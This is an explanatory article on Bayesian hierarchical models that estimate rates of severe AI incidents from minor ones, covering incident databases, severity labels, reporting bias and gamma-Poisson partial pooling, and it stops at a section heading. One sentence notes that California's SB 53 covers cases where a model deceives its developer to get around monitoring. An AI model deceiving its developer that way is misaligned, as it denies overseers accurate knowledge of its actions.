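# Bayesian hierarchical models that estimate severe AI incidents from minor ones

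## Why use minor AI incidents to estimate severe ones?

A Bayesian hierarchical model estimates several related quantities together. It treats them as draws from a common distribution, whose parameters it also estimates from the data. Such models are useful when some groups have many observations and others have few or none. AI incidents fit this description because public databases hold hundreds of records of minor harm, while the most severe kinds of incident have happened rarely or never.

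Aviation has a similar imbalance and better records. A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway. Kolomiiets (2026), in *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, gives the official United States count for fiscal year 2024 as 1,758 incursions, including nine in the two most severe categories. Since the country has more than 500 airports with control towers, nearly all of them had no severe incursions that year. A count of zero does not mean an airport had no risk. The other 1,749 incursions are also evidence about that risk, if we know how minor incursions relate to severe ones.

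### Incidents, severity tiers and exposure

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. This is close to the definition behind the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from media reports. The database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Legal definitions are narrower, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already occurred, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, also covers some events that come before any harm, including certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around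 monitoring. The broad definition is more useful for estimating severe incidents from minor ones, because near misses and small harms make up most of the data.

A severity tier is one level on an ordered scale of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Abraham and colleagues sorted 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025 into four tiers and counted 33 negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and 0 severe. A tier can be empty because of how people labelled the incidents. Here, the severity ratings came from a database field about national-security impact, and two well-known fatal crashes, involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, did not receive the "severe" label.

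Exposure is the amount of use over which an analyst counts incidents, such as miles driven or years of operation. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. Without a measure of exposure, a count is hard to interpret because it depends on how often each use causes harm, how much use there is, and how readily people report incidents. In the autonomous-vehicle data, for instance, the monthly number of incidents rose very slightly, while the number per million miles driven fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, but an increase in driving could raise the count even if each mile became safer.

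The same data show 39 incidents between December 2020 and November 2024, against 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. Even this figure is rough, because the mileage covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere. Other kinds of AI incident have no natural unit of exposure. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to approximate exposure by the popularity of open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub.

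### The Poisson model for counts

The usual starting point for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. If incidents happen independently of one another at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing exactly k of them in exposure T is

P(k) = exp(−rT) × (rT)^k / k!

The mean and variance of this distribution are both rT, and both properties can be used to check the model against data. The 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents occurred over 128 months, an average of 0.59 a month. A Poisson distribution with that mean predicts no incidents in about 56% of months, and the actual share was 57%. Abraham and colleagues found that the variance of the monthly counts was only 1.2 times the mean, and a more flexible distribution fitted the data barely better.

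Counts of deepfake incidents varied nearly twice as much as a Poisson model allows, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to single famous cases that set off a burst of attention. The model's assumption that incidents are independent can also fail because one AI model runs in many places, so one fault produces many harms. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether such repeats count as one incident or many, and the choice can change a count by several orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm, and found 12 entries from 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. An analyst who counts instances and treats them as independent will be far too confident in the resulting rate.

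### Why an empty tier gives so little

The natural estimate of a rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. For an empty tier this is zero, whether the exposure is one week or a century. A more informative approach is to ask how high the rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of seeing nothing. With k = 0 the Poisson formula reduces to exp(−rT). The conventional 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

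exp(−rT) = 0.05

rT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0

r ≈ 3/T

If five years pass without a catastrophic AI incident, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/5, or 0.6 incidents a year. That rules out only rates above roughly one catastrophe every 20 months. A true rate of one per decade would produce five quiet years 61% of the time, and a rate of one per century would do so 95% of the time. The record is consistent with both rates, though the difference between them is very large for most decisions. Measuring exposure in years also gives every year equal weight. If the use of AI is growing quickly, the past five years contain less opportunity for harm than the next five will.

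Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes its use for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, and warns that the drug may still cause them. The review also notes that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than the true one. This happens because 3/T is a ceiling, which people tend to read as an estimate.

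The best-known application to an AI system is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

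Kalra and Paddock found that less severe outcomes are far easier to study. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the number of deaths, so a fleet without injuries would need only about 4 million miles to meet the corresponding test. Minor incidents are statistically appealing because evidence about them builds up many times faster, and some of it may carry over to the next tier of severity.

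### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The rule of three gives a bound on the rate but doesn't give the probability of any particular rate. Bayesian statistics does, but it requires an extra input called the prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown rate before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible rate. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution for the rate after seeing the data.

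Suppose an analyst considers only three possible rates of catastrophe, and five years then pass without a catastrophe.

| Rate per year | Prior | Likelihood of no event in five years | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (one every two years) | 20% | 0.082 | 0.016 | 2% |
| 0.1 (one per decade) | 30% | 0.607 | 0.182 | 27% |
| 0.01 (one per century) | 50% | 0.951 | 0.476 | 71% |

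The quiet years nearly rule out the highest rate. They do much less to distinguish between the other two, because their likelihoods, 0.607 and 0.951, are fairly close. The average rate across all three falls from 0.135 a year under the prior to 0.046 under the posterior.

A second analyst starts with 20%, 50% and 30% on the same three rates. After the same five years, this analyst has 3%, 50% and 47%, and an average rate of 0.068 a year. The two analysts still disagree about whether one per decade or one per century is more likely. More years without a severe incident would bring their estimates together, but slowly. When a tier is empty, the posterior mostly reflects the prior, so it is worth looking for more evidence in the tiers that have incidents.

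### Three ways to treat the tiers

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 AI incidents in five years reach at least the minor tier. Ten of them reach the moderate tier, and none becomes severe. The escalation probability is the chance that an incident that reaches one tier goes on to reach the next.

An analyst can estimate the rate for each tier separately, which requires no assumption about how the tiers relate. This gives 40 incidents a year that are at least minor, with a margin of about 6 either way, and 2 a year that are at least moderate, with much wider relative uncertainty. For severe incidents it gives zero, with an upper bound of 0.6 a year. Because each estimate uses only that tier's data, the result for severe incidents would be the same if nobody had recorded the 200 minor ones.

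Alternatively, the analyst can assume one fixed ratio between tiers, a form of full pooling. One in 20 minor incidents became moderate, so one in 20 moderate incidents should become severe. Ten moderate incidents then imply half a severe incident in five years, or 0.1 a year. This estimate is definite, but it depends entirely on moderate incidents escalating as often as minor ones. If the true escalation probability from moderate to severe is one in 200, the rate is 0.01 a year instead. The data cannot distinguish between these two probabilities, because ten moderate incidents without an escalation rule out only probabilities above about 26%.

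Partial pooling lies between these two. The analyst estimates the tiers jointly and treats the escalation probabilities as different but related draws from a common distribution. The observed one in 20 moves the estimate for the unobserved step towards itself but does not fully determine it. The size of the shift depends on how much escalation probabilities vary, which the analyst also estimates where the data allow. A single observed step provides almost no information about this variation, so it helps to have records from several kinds of AI system or from a scale with more tiers. Kolomiiets applies the same principle to airports, where the model moves a rate based on few events towards the group average by an amount calculated from the spread among airports.

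*Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025), a psychiatry study of young inpatients with autism, shows how far the three methods can differ on the same data. It estimates how many further aggressive episodes each episode directly triggers on average. It groups the data by patient rather than by severity tier, but the statistical choice is the same. Separate estimates for each patient gave an average of 0.717, with an uncertainty of 0.139. Full pooling gave a higher figure, 0.899, because patients with very frequent episodes dominated the data, and its uncertainty was only 0.015. Partial pooling gave 0.742 with an uncertainty of 0.026, which is close to the separate estimates and much more precise. The fully pooled figure had the narrowest interval but would have misled clinicians most, because it implies about three times as many follow-on episodes as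 the partially pooled one, counting those triggered indirectly.

### What the estimate is for

Such a model produces a probability distribution for the yearly rate of severe incidents. A single best guess would hide how little anyone knows about an event that has not happened. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe one possible use, in which developers model the risk and regulators compare the results with a tolerable level set in advance. They recommend Bayesian methods for AI because historical data are scarce and expert judgment has to fill part of the gap. For high-stakes decisions, they also favour presenting a family of risk curves, so that decision-makers can see the disagreement among experts.

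Suppose a regulator will tolerate no more than one catastrophe every 20 years, a rate of 0.05 per year. The first of the two invented analysts puts the chance that the true rate exceeds this limit at 29%, and the second puts it at 53%, although both have seen the same five years of data. The regulator's decision could therefore depend on which analyst it asked.

The estimate thus depends on expert priors and on the link between tiers, meaning the assumed relation between the rate of incidents in one tier and the rate in the next. No published model appears to combine the two fully for AI incidents, so most of the experience with them comes from other fields. Across the airports that Kolomiiets studied, for example, the rank correlation between the frequency and severity of incursions was −0.08, which is close to zero. An airport with many incursions has more events that could turn into a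 disaster, but the number of incursions is almost no help in predicting what share of them will be severe, so that share has to be estimated from other evidence.

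## Which AI incident records give severity, and how reliable are the labels?

A model that connects severity tiers needs a count of the incidents in each tier. For AI, the main public sources that might provide these counts are the AI Incident Database, the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Only the Tracker grades incidents on a scale with several levels of harm, and a language model assigns the grades.

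### What the three collections count

The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 entries from May to July 2026, which brought its numbering to 1,618. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, and editors review them. The database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of these schemes covers the whole database, so the entries have no common measure of severity.

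The OECD's monitor is much larger because software collects its entries from news articles. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, up from about 15,355 in late May. Each entry has a "severity" field, but its main values are "AI incident" and "hazard", which don't grade the harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. A May 2026 entry about deepfake images of an Indian actress is labelled "AI incident". According to an AI-written note on another entry, an article about possible espionage and attacks on infrastructure describes a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. The total also depends on how much journalists write about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention.

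The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity ratings to the reports in the AI Incident Database. A language model rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, using five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The initiative's overview, *How is AI harming us?*, puts the current total at 1,600 incidents. The ratings apply to single incidents, so they leave out harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses from automation.

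| Collection | Latest total | Source of entries | Who assigns severity | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,618 (July 2026) | Submitted reports, after review by editors | Nobody, for the database as a whole | No common scale |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 (November 2026) | News articles | Software | Incident or hazard |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 | AI Incident Database | A language model | Five levels for each of 13 kinds of harm |

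### Mandatory reports of serious incidents

Reports that companies must file by law could supply better counts for the severe tiers, but so far the laws cover few systems, and none requires the authorities to publish the reports. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found such laws only in the European Union, in California and, from 2027, in New York. The EU's AI Act applies to providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems and to providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The American laws apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models.

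Reporting deadlines get shorter as the harm gets worse. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems allow two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days in other cases. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition of a reportable incident.

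China may also belong on the list. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count it among the jurisdictions that mandate reporting, because its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the government. Companies must report this content regardless of how much harm it causes, so the reports would add little to a count of severe incidents.

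Under these laws, regulators will tend to receive reports of severe incidents but not minor ones. The AI Act's definition excludes near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI. A regulator that receives reports of only serious incidents cannot work out what share of lesser incidents become serious. Aviation has dealt with this by adding voluntary reporting. According to Wei and Heim, the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight such programmes for different groups of employees, including pilots, dispatchers and technicians.

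### How the Tracker rates severity

The software described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) calls a language model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports and lists the harms they describe. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. The model also writes a short justification for each decision, which lets a person trace a wrong rating to its cause.

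The most detailed public analysis of the ratings is by Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. They used the Tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents and the original ten kinds of harm. Each incident has three severity ratings for each kind, one for direct harm, one for indirect harm, and one for harm that the model inferred from the description. This makes 30 ratings per incident, which range from 0 to 5 in the data.

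In the Tracker, 1,166 incidents are at level 1 for direct financial harm and ten are at level 5. The level 1 incidents are not all small losses, because that level ("negligible") includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. A deepfake that cost nobody any money can be at the same level as a trivial loss. An analyst estimating the probability of escalation would therefore do better to start from level 2.

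The choice among the three kinds of rating also affects how harms rank. Giudici and colleagues calculated an index of how close the ratings are to the top of the scale. Financial harm ranks fourth of the ten kinds of harm with the direct ratings and first with the inferred ones. Some kinds of harm have almost no incidents in the upper tiers. In an older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident was rated above negligible for direct environmental damage.

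Giudici and colleagues treat the levels as ordered but not evenly spaced, so level 4 is worse than level 3 by an unknown amount. Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same amount of harm for privacy as for physical injury. The step up to the top level can be very large. On a related scale, which MIT FutureTech used in a survey of experts, the "catastrophic" level starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial damage. The Tracker's level 5 presumably starts much lower, since ten incidents have already reached it for direct financial harm.

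Uneven steps between severity levels are especially a problem for partial pooling. An analyst who pools escalation probabilities assumes that the chance of escalating from level 2 to level 3 is some guide to the chance of escalating from level 4 to level 5. If harm triples at the first step and grows a thousandfold at the second, there is little reason to expect similar probabilities.

### How often the ratings are wrong

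Mylius spot-checked the early ratings against human judgments. The checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from what a person would give. Disagreements were more common for harms that depend on interpretation, such as damage to democratic norms, than for harms that people can count.

A later pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested the human judgments too. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm, giving 100 pairs of severity ratings. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, which is conventionally considered only "fair". Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

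Several language models agreed with the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This supports using language models to save labour, but it doesn't show that the severity labels are accurate, because the human standard was weak. The ten incidents also came from different domains of risk and were not selected to test the highest severity levels. The study therefore gives little information about how often a minor incident is rated catastrophic, the error that matters most when severe incidents are rare.

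The MIT group plans to reclassify the whole database with a different model and revised instructions. This may improve the ratings, but tier counts from before and after the change will not be directly comparable. An analyst who wants to track severity over time will need to run one version of the classifier on incidents from all years.

### Severity labels in the self-driving data

Abraham and colleagues used severity labels to look for a trend in their 75 self-driving incidents. They weighted the four tiers 1, 3, 10 and 50, then compared the monthly weighted total with the monthly count. The count showed no clear trend (p = 0.775), since chance alone would often produce a slope at least as steep. The weighted total rose, with a p-value of 0.078, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They suggest that incidents may be becoming more serious while their number stays about the same.

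The evidence for this is thin, because 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial". One involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire in 2017, and another concerned allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Only the third, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, was a collision involving a self-driving car. A model of severe crashes that used this tier would therefore be based mostly on other kinds of incidents.

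A few labels can also change the trend. The 75 incidents have a combined weight of 180. The fatal Tesla and Uber crashes of 2016 and 2018 are in the two lowest tiers. If both were labeled severe, the combined weight would be about 276, and the two crashes would make up more than a third of it. Since both happened in the first half of the period, the weighted trend would be slightly downward instead of upward.

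The effect on an escalation probability is just as large. With the original labels, none of the three incidents rated at least substantial were severe. If the two fatal crashes are relabeled as severe, the figure becomes two out of five. Road-safety researchers avoid much of this problem by defining severity through physical outcomes, such as a death or an incapacitating injury, and the robotaxi company Waymo takes a similar approach in the crash data it publishes.

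### How a few wrong labels fill an empty tier

Suppose a database holds 1,000 minor incidents and one severe incident, and the classifier puts 0.5% of the minor ones in the severe tier. Those five mistakes raise the count of severe incidents from one to six. If the data cover five years, the estimated rate of severe incidents is 1.2 a year instead of 0.2.

The same reasoning applies to any two tiers. Let S and M be the true numbers of severe and minor incidents, s the share of severe incidents that receive the right label, and f the share of minor incidents that wrongly receive the severe label. Then

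expected number of severe labels = s × S + f × M

When M is a thousand times S, the second term exceeds the first unless f is below about one in a thousand. Mistakes in the other direction hardly affect the minor tier. If the classifier labels the one severe incident as minor, the minor count rises only from 1,000 to 1,001, but the severe tier loses its only real event.

Knowing the error rate helps only partly, because the number of false labels varies by chance. If it follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of five, six or more false labels will occur 38% of the time even when there has been no severe incident. Subtracting the expected five from the six and concluding that one severe incident took place ignores this variation. A proper correction includes it, which leaves a wide posterior for the true number.

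It is also hard to show that the error rate, f, is low enough. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to check 3,000 minor incidents and find none falsely labeled severe to be 95% confident that f is below one in a thousand. The AI Incident Database does not contain that many incidents. Even if the 100 paired ratings in the MIT pilot had been independent and free of error, they could not have shown with the same confidence that f is below 3%.

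The risk grows if the analyst gives each incident the highest of its 30 Tracker ratings. If each rating independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly placed at the top level, the chance that an incident receives at least one false top rating is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%. Among 1,000 minor incidents, about 140 would appear catastrophic.

The most practical remedy is to have people reread every incident labeled severe. In the first example, this means reading six files. It would remove most of the false severe labels, though experts may still disagree on borderline cases. Finding severe incidents mislabeled as minor takes much more work. Both kinds of error do more damage in a hierarchical model, because partial pooling can spread an inflated escalation probability to other tiers or types of AI system.

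### When severe incidents are more likely to be reported

Even with perfect labels, a database contains only the incidents that someone reported. If r is the true rate in a tier, T the exposure and p the probability that an incident in that tier enters the database, then

expected count = r × T × p

The ratio between two tiers is therefore off by a factor that depends on how they are reported:

recorded severe / recorded minor = (true severe / true minor) × (p for severe / p for minor)

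If severe and minor incidents are equally likely to be reported, the two probabilities cancel, and the ratio of severe to minor incidents is correct even when most go unreported. The probabilities probably differ, because a death attracts more attention than a small error. Abraham and colleagues warn that media-based records include too few minor events and too many high-profile ones.

The invented example from the previous section had 200 incidents in five years, ten of which reached the moderate tier. Suppose the database captures 5% of the incidents that stayed minor and 50% of the moderate ones.

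| | Stayed minor | Became moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 190 | 10 |
| Probability of being reported | 5% | 50% |
| Estimated true number | 3,800 | 20 |

The correction lowers the escalation probability from the recorded one in 20 to 20 in 3,820, or about one in 191. An analyst who applies the same ratio to the step from moderate to severe would now expect 20/191, or about 0.1, severe incidents in five years, a rate of 0.02 a year. Without the correction, the estimate was 0.1 a year, almost five times as high. The estimate fell because the correction doubled the number of moderate incidents but reduced the escalation probability by a factor of almost ten.

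Severe incidents can also go unreported, for example if a company settles privately with the victims. This could make escalation look rarer than it is.

An analyst cannot tell from the counts alone which correction is right. The expected count is 10 a year if 100 incidents occur and each has a 10% chance of being reported, but it is also 10 if 20 occur and each has a 50% chance. More years of the same data would only give a more precise estimate of the incident rate multiplied by the chance of reporting. To separate the two, the analyst needs outside evidence about reporting or a prior for the chance of reporting.

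Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month, while the database never had more than four incidents, and the correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123. After Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records fell to almost zero, but the count in the database, which relies on media reports, rose because of the news coverage.

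This example also shows that reporting can change over time. If journalists become more interested in minor AI failures, the recorded share of severe incidents will fall even if AI has not become safer. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, so records for the most recent months are incomplete. If severe incidents are reported faster, they will make up too large a share of those records.

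Some industries have measured what share of their incidents gets reported. For example, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation authority's reporting systems. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for most kinds of AI incident. Mengesha and colleagues therefore use the harm recorded in incident databases only as a lower bound on the true amount. They recommend giving no estimate if experts cannot narrow the plausible range to within a factor of 100.

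### A model that corrects for wrong labels

One published analysis of AI incidents, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), corrects its counts for labelling errors. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks for applications that use language models, in an order chosen by expert vote. The analysis compares that vote with recorded incidents. Lambros and Wilson both lead the OWASP project, but their analysis is separate from the official list.

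Of the initial 7,714 records, 6,639 received usable labels. Of the labeled records, 6,297 came from public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of AI-related harms and controversies. Three language models independently assigned each record to one of 20 risk types or to none.

To measure how often the labels were wrong, Lambros and Wilson checked 323 of them by hand, and one reviewer judged a further set of 1,200 incidents. Precision is the share of incidents under a label that belong there. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads, but only 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which store text in numerical form. The lower figure is close to the precision of the severe tier in the example above, where one label in six was correct.

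The two measures correct a count in opposite directions:

estimated true count = number of labels × precision / recall

Suppose a category has 100 labels, a precision of 13% and a recall of 50% (the recall is an invented figure). About 13 of the labels are correct, and these are half of all the true cases, so the estimate is 26 true cases. The full model gives precision and recall their own probability distributions, so the estimate includes the uncertainty in both.

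Lambros and Wilson modeled the counts themselves with a negative binomial distribution, which resembles the Poisson but has an extra parameter that allows the variance to exceed the mean. In its most common form, a count with mean m has variance m + a × m², so the variance increases with a. Setting a to zero gives the Poisson model.

Where they had no measurements, they used priors. They had not checked the precision of any label in the AIAAIC data, so they treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For 16 of the 20 risk types, they also had no measurement of recall in that data, so they used a beta distribution, Beta(1, 101), with a mean of about 1%. An analyst would arrive at this distribution by first treating every recall value as equally likely and then seeing the classifier miss all of 100 true cases.

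Under that prior, recall is almost certainly low, but its exact value is uncertain, with a central 90% range of about 0.05% to 2.9%. If ten labels have a precision of 50%, five are correct, and dividing five by recall gives anything from about 170 to 9,800 true incidents across that range. In this case, the estimate depends far more on the prior for recall than on the ten labels.

Lambros and Wilson then drew 16,000 samples from the posterior and ranked the risks in each one. The disclosure of sensitive information ranked fairly definitely between first and sixth, but other risks could be anywhere from sixth to 20th. The rankings agreed only weakly with the expert vote, with a weighted kappa of 0.20 and a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came 12th in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson think this is partly because developers already defend against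 it, so fewer attacks succeed and become public. The persistent poisoning of a model's memory ranked fourth with the experts and 16th in the data, perhaps because the threat is too new to have left many records.

### The fixed blend of votes and data

Lambros and Wilson combined the two rankings by putting the votes of about 29 practitioners and the incident rates on a common scale, then weighting the votes 0.75 and the incident rates 0.25. For three risks whose recall they could not estimate, they used the votes alone. Prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information ranked highest, with 99% and 95% probabilities of being in the top three.

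The weights are based on a judgment that the list should mainly reflect expert opinion. They don't come from the data, so they would be the same with 60 incidents or 60,000. In an ordinary Bayesian update, an expert prior has less influence as evidence accumulates. Fixed weights are easy to explain and protect the ranking from a poor dataset, but much better data would not automatically count for more.

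The correction relies on a single reviewer, who judged all 1,200 incidents and overruled the language models' consensus on 553 of them. No second person checked those decisions. About 38% of the reviewed incidents belonged to none of the 20 risk types, yet the classifier behind the ranking assigned every incident to one of them. The order of the risks was more stable than the counts. Its rank correlation with the order based on the reviewer's labels was 0.918, and none of four alternative language models did significantly better.

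The OWASP model ranks types of risk by frequency and does not estimate severity. An analyst could adapt its method by measuring precision and recall for each severity tier and correcting the tier counts as the model corrects counts of risk types. Reviewers would need a sample with many apparently severe incidents, because a random sample would contain too few to measure precision for the most severe tiers. The model would also need to link the tiers, because Lambros and Wilson correct each risk type separately.

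### Published models of AI incidents

As of December 2026, no published model appears to estimate AI incident rates by partial pooling across severity tiers. Several studies include parts of such a model. Abraham and colleagues adjust counts for exposure and reporting delays, but account for severity with fixed weights. Giudici and colleagues describe the distribution of severity ratings without estimating incident rates. Mengesha and colleagues estimate trends in harm and exposure and carry the uncertainty in both through to their results, but they model one kind of harm at a time. There is also at least one forecast of future entries in the AI Incident Database.

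Sidhu and colleagues still consider it an open problem which forecasting methods from other safety-critical fields would suit AI incidents. The statistical methods for a model that estimates severe incidents from minor ones already exist, but the data are harder to get. An analyst would need severity labels with known error rates, an estimate of how reporting varies between severity tiers, and a measure of exposure. Self-driving cars come closest to providing these, because companies must report collisions and the miles they drive.

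## How does partial pooling estimate a rate from few or no events?

Partial pooling uses the records of similar AI products to estimate a small positive incident rate for a product that has had no incidents. The method is easiest to follow within one severity tier, where each group is a product or application domain and all counts refer to the same level of harm.

Banks have a similar shortage of data on operational losses, such as those from fraud or system failures. In *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, Shevchenko and Peters (2013) explain that a bank's own records may cover only five years and contain few or no large losses for many types of risk. International rules therefore required banks with their own risk models to also use data from other banks. A short record can also make a risk look far too high. In *The Structural Modelling of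 Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006) imagine an event with a true rate of one per century that happens to occur in the first two years of record-keeping. The observed rate is then one every two years, or 50 times the true rate.

### The gamma-Poisson update

The usual prior for a Poisson rate is the gamma distribution, which covers all positive values. It has two parameters, a shape a and a rate b. Here b is measured in units of exposure, such as years, and is not itself an incident rate. Leaving out constants that do not depend on the incident rate r, the prior is

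p(r) ∝ r^(a−1) × exp(−br)

Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². If n events occur in exposure T, the part of the Poisson likelihood that depends on r is r^n × exp(−rT). Multiplying the two gives

r^(a−1) × exp(−br) × r^n × exp(−rT) = r^(a+n−1) × exp(−(b+T)r)

This is another gamma distribution, with shape a + n and rate b + T, so

posterior mean = (a + n) / (b + T)

The prior therefore works like an earlier record of a events in b years, to which the analyst adds the new events and the new exposure. The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the group's own rate, n/T, and the prior mean, a/b:

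posterior mean = w × n/T + (1 − w) × a/b, where w = T / (T + b)

In an invented example, the prior has a = 2 and b = 4 years, so its mean is 0.5 incidents a year. After two years of data, the weight on the product's own record is 2/6, or one third. A product with no incidents gets an estimate of 2/6, or 0.33 a year, instead of 0. A product with five incidents gets 7/6, or 1.17 a year, instead of 2.5. With one incident, the product's own rate equals the prior mean, so the estimate stays at 0.5.

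The posterior also shows how uncertain these estimates are. For the product without incidents, the central 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.93 a year. The rule of three, which uses only the product's own record, gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.5 a year, while the posterior gives 0.79.

Partial pooling lowers the estimate for a product that had five incidents because the products with the highest counts tend to be both risky and unlucky. Even if 20 products all had a true rate of 0.5 incidents a year, there would be a 32% chance that at least one had four or more in two years. *The dark side of the force*, an article on combining medical studies, describes the same problem in a programme for premature infants at eight sites, where analysts who estimate each site separately risk mistaking chance for a real difference.

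With b = 4, the weight on a product's own record grows from 33% after two years to 83% after 20. Shevchenko and Wüthrich illustrate this by simulating a bank's losses at a true rate of 0.6 a year and estimating that rate, starting from an expert's prior with a mean of 0.5. The bank had no losses in its first four years, so its observed rate stayed at zero. The Bayesian estimate fell to 0.436 after one year, 0.385 after two and about 0.32 after four. By the eighth year, the observed rate and the Bayesian estimate were close.

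The update assumes that the true rate stays constant, so uncertainty about the rate shrinks towards zero as exposure grows. A constant rate is a strong assumption for an AI product whose developer keeps replacing the underlying model. Shevchenko and Wüthrich suggest setting a minimum for the posterior variance, as some insurance models do. An analyst could also treat each major version as a separate group.

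### Estimating the prior from all the groups

So far a and b have been treated as known. In a hierarchical model, the analyst estimates them from all the groups together. They are called hyperparameters because they describe the distribution that the groups' rates come from.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 products have each run for two years. Eight had no moderate incidents, seven had one, four had two and one had five. That makes 20 incidents in 40 product-years, an average rate of 0.5 a year. The 20 observed rates have a variance of 0.368. Part of this is chance, because even products with the same true rate would have different counts. The Poisson model puts the chance part at the average rate divided by the exposure:

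0.5 / 2 = 0.25

The remaining 0.118 is an estimate of the variance between the true rates. Since a gamma distribution has mean a/b and variance a/b²,

b = mean / variance = 0.5 / 0.118 ≈ 4.2 years

a = mean × b ≈ 2.1

Rounding to a = 2 and b = 4 gives the prior from the earlier example.

| Incidents in two years | Number of products | Own rate per year | Partially pooled rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
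| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.17 |

This calculation follows Shevchenko and Wüthrich's method for pooling losses across banks. They also show how to find the values of a and b that make all the observed counts most likely. Both methods can handle groups of different sizes by giving each group its own exposure.

The subtraction can also give a negative number, and the method then sets the variance to zero. In this example, the variance is above zero only because of the product with five incidents. The other 19 products vary slightly less than chance alone would produce, so without that product the estimated variance is zero and every product gets the same rate of 0.39 a year.

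Missing groups can also distort the estimate. Shevchenko and Wüthrich point out that data on bank losses usually omit banks that collapsed. Data on only the AI products still on sale would similarly omit those withdrawn after serious failures. The estimated average rate and spread would then probably both be too low.

### How the spread sets the strength of pooling

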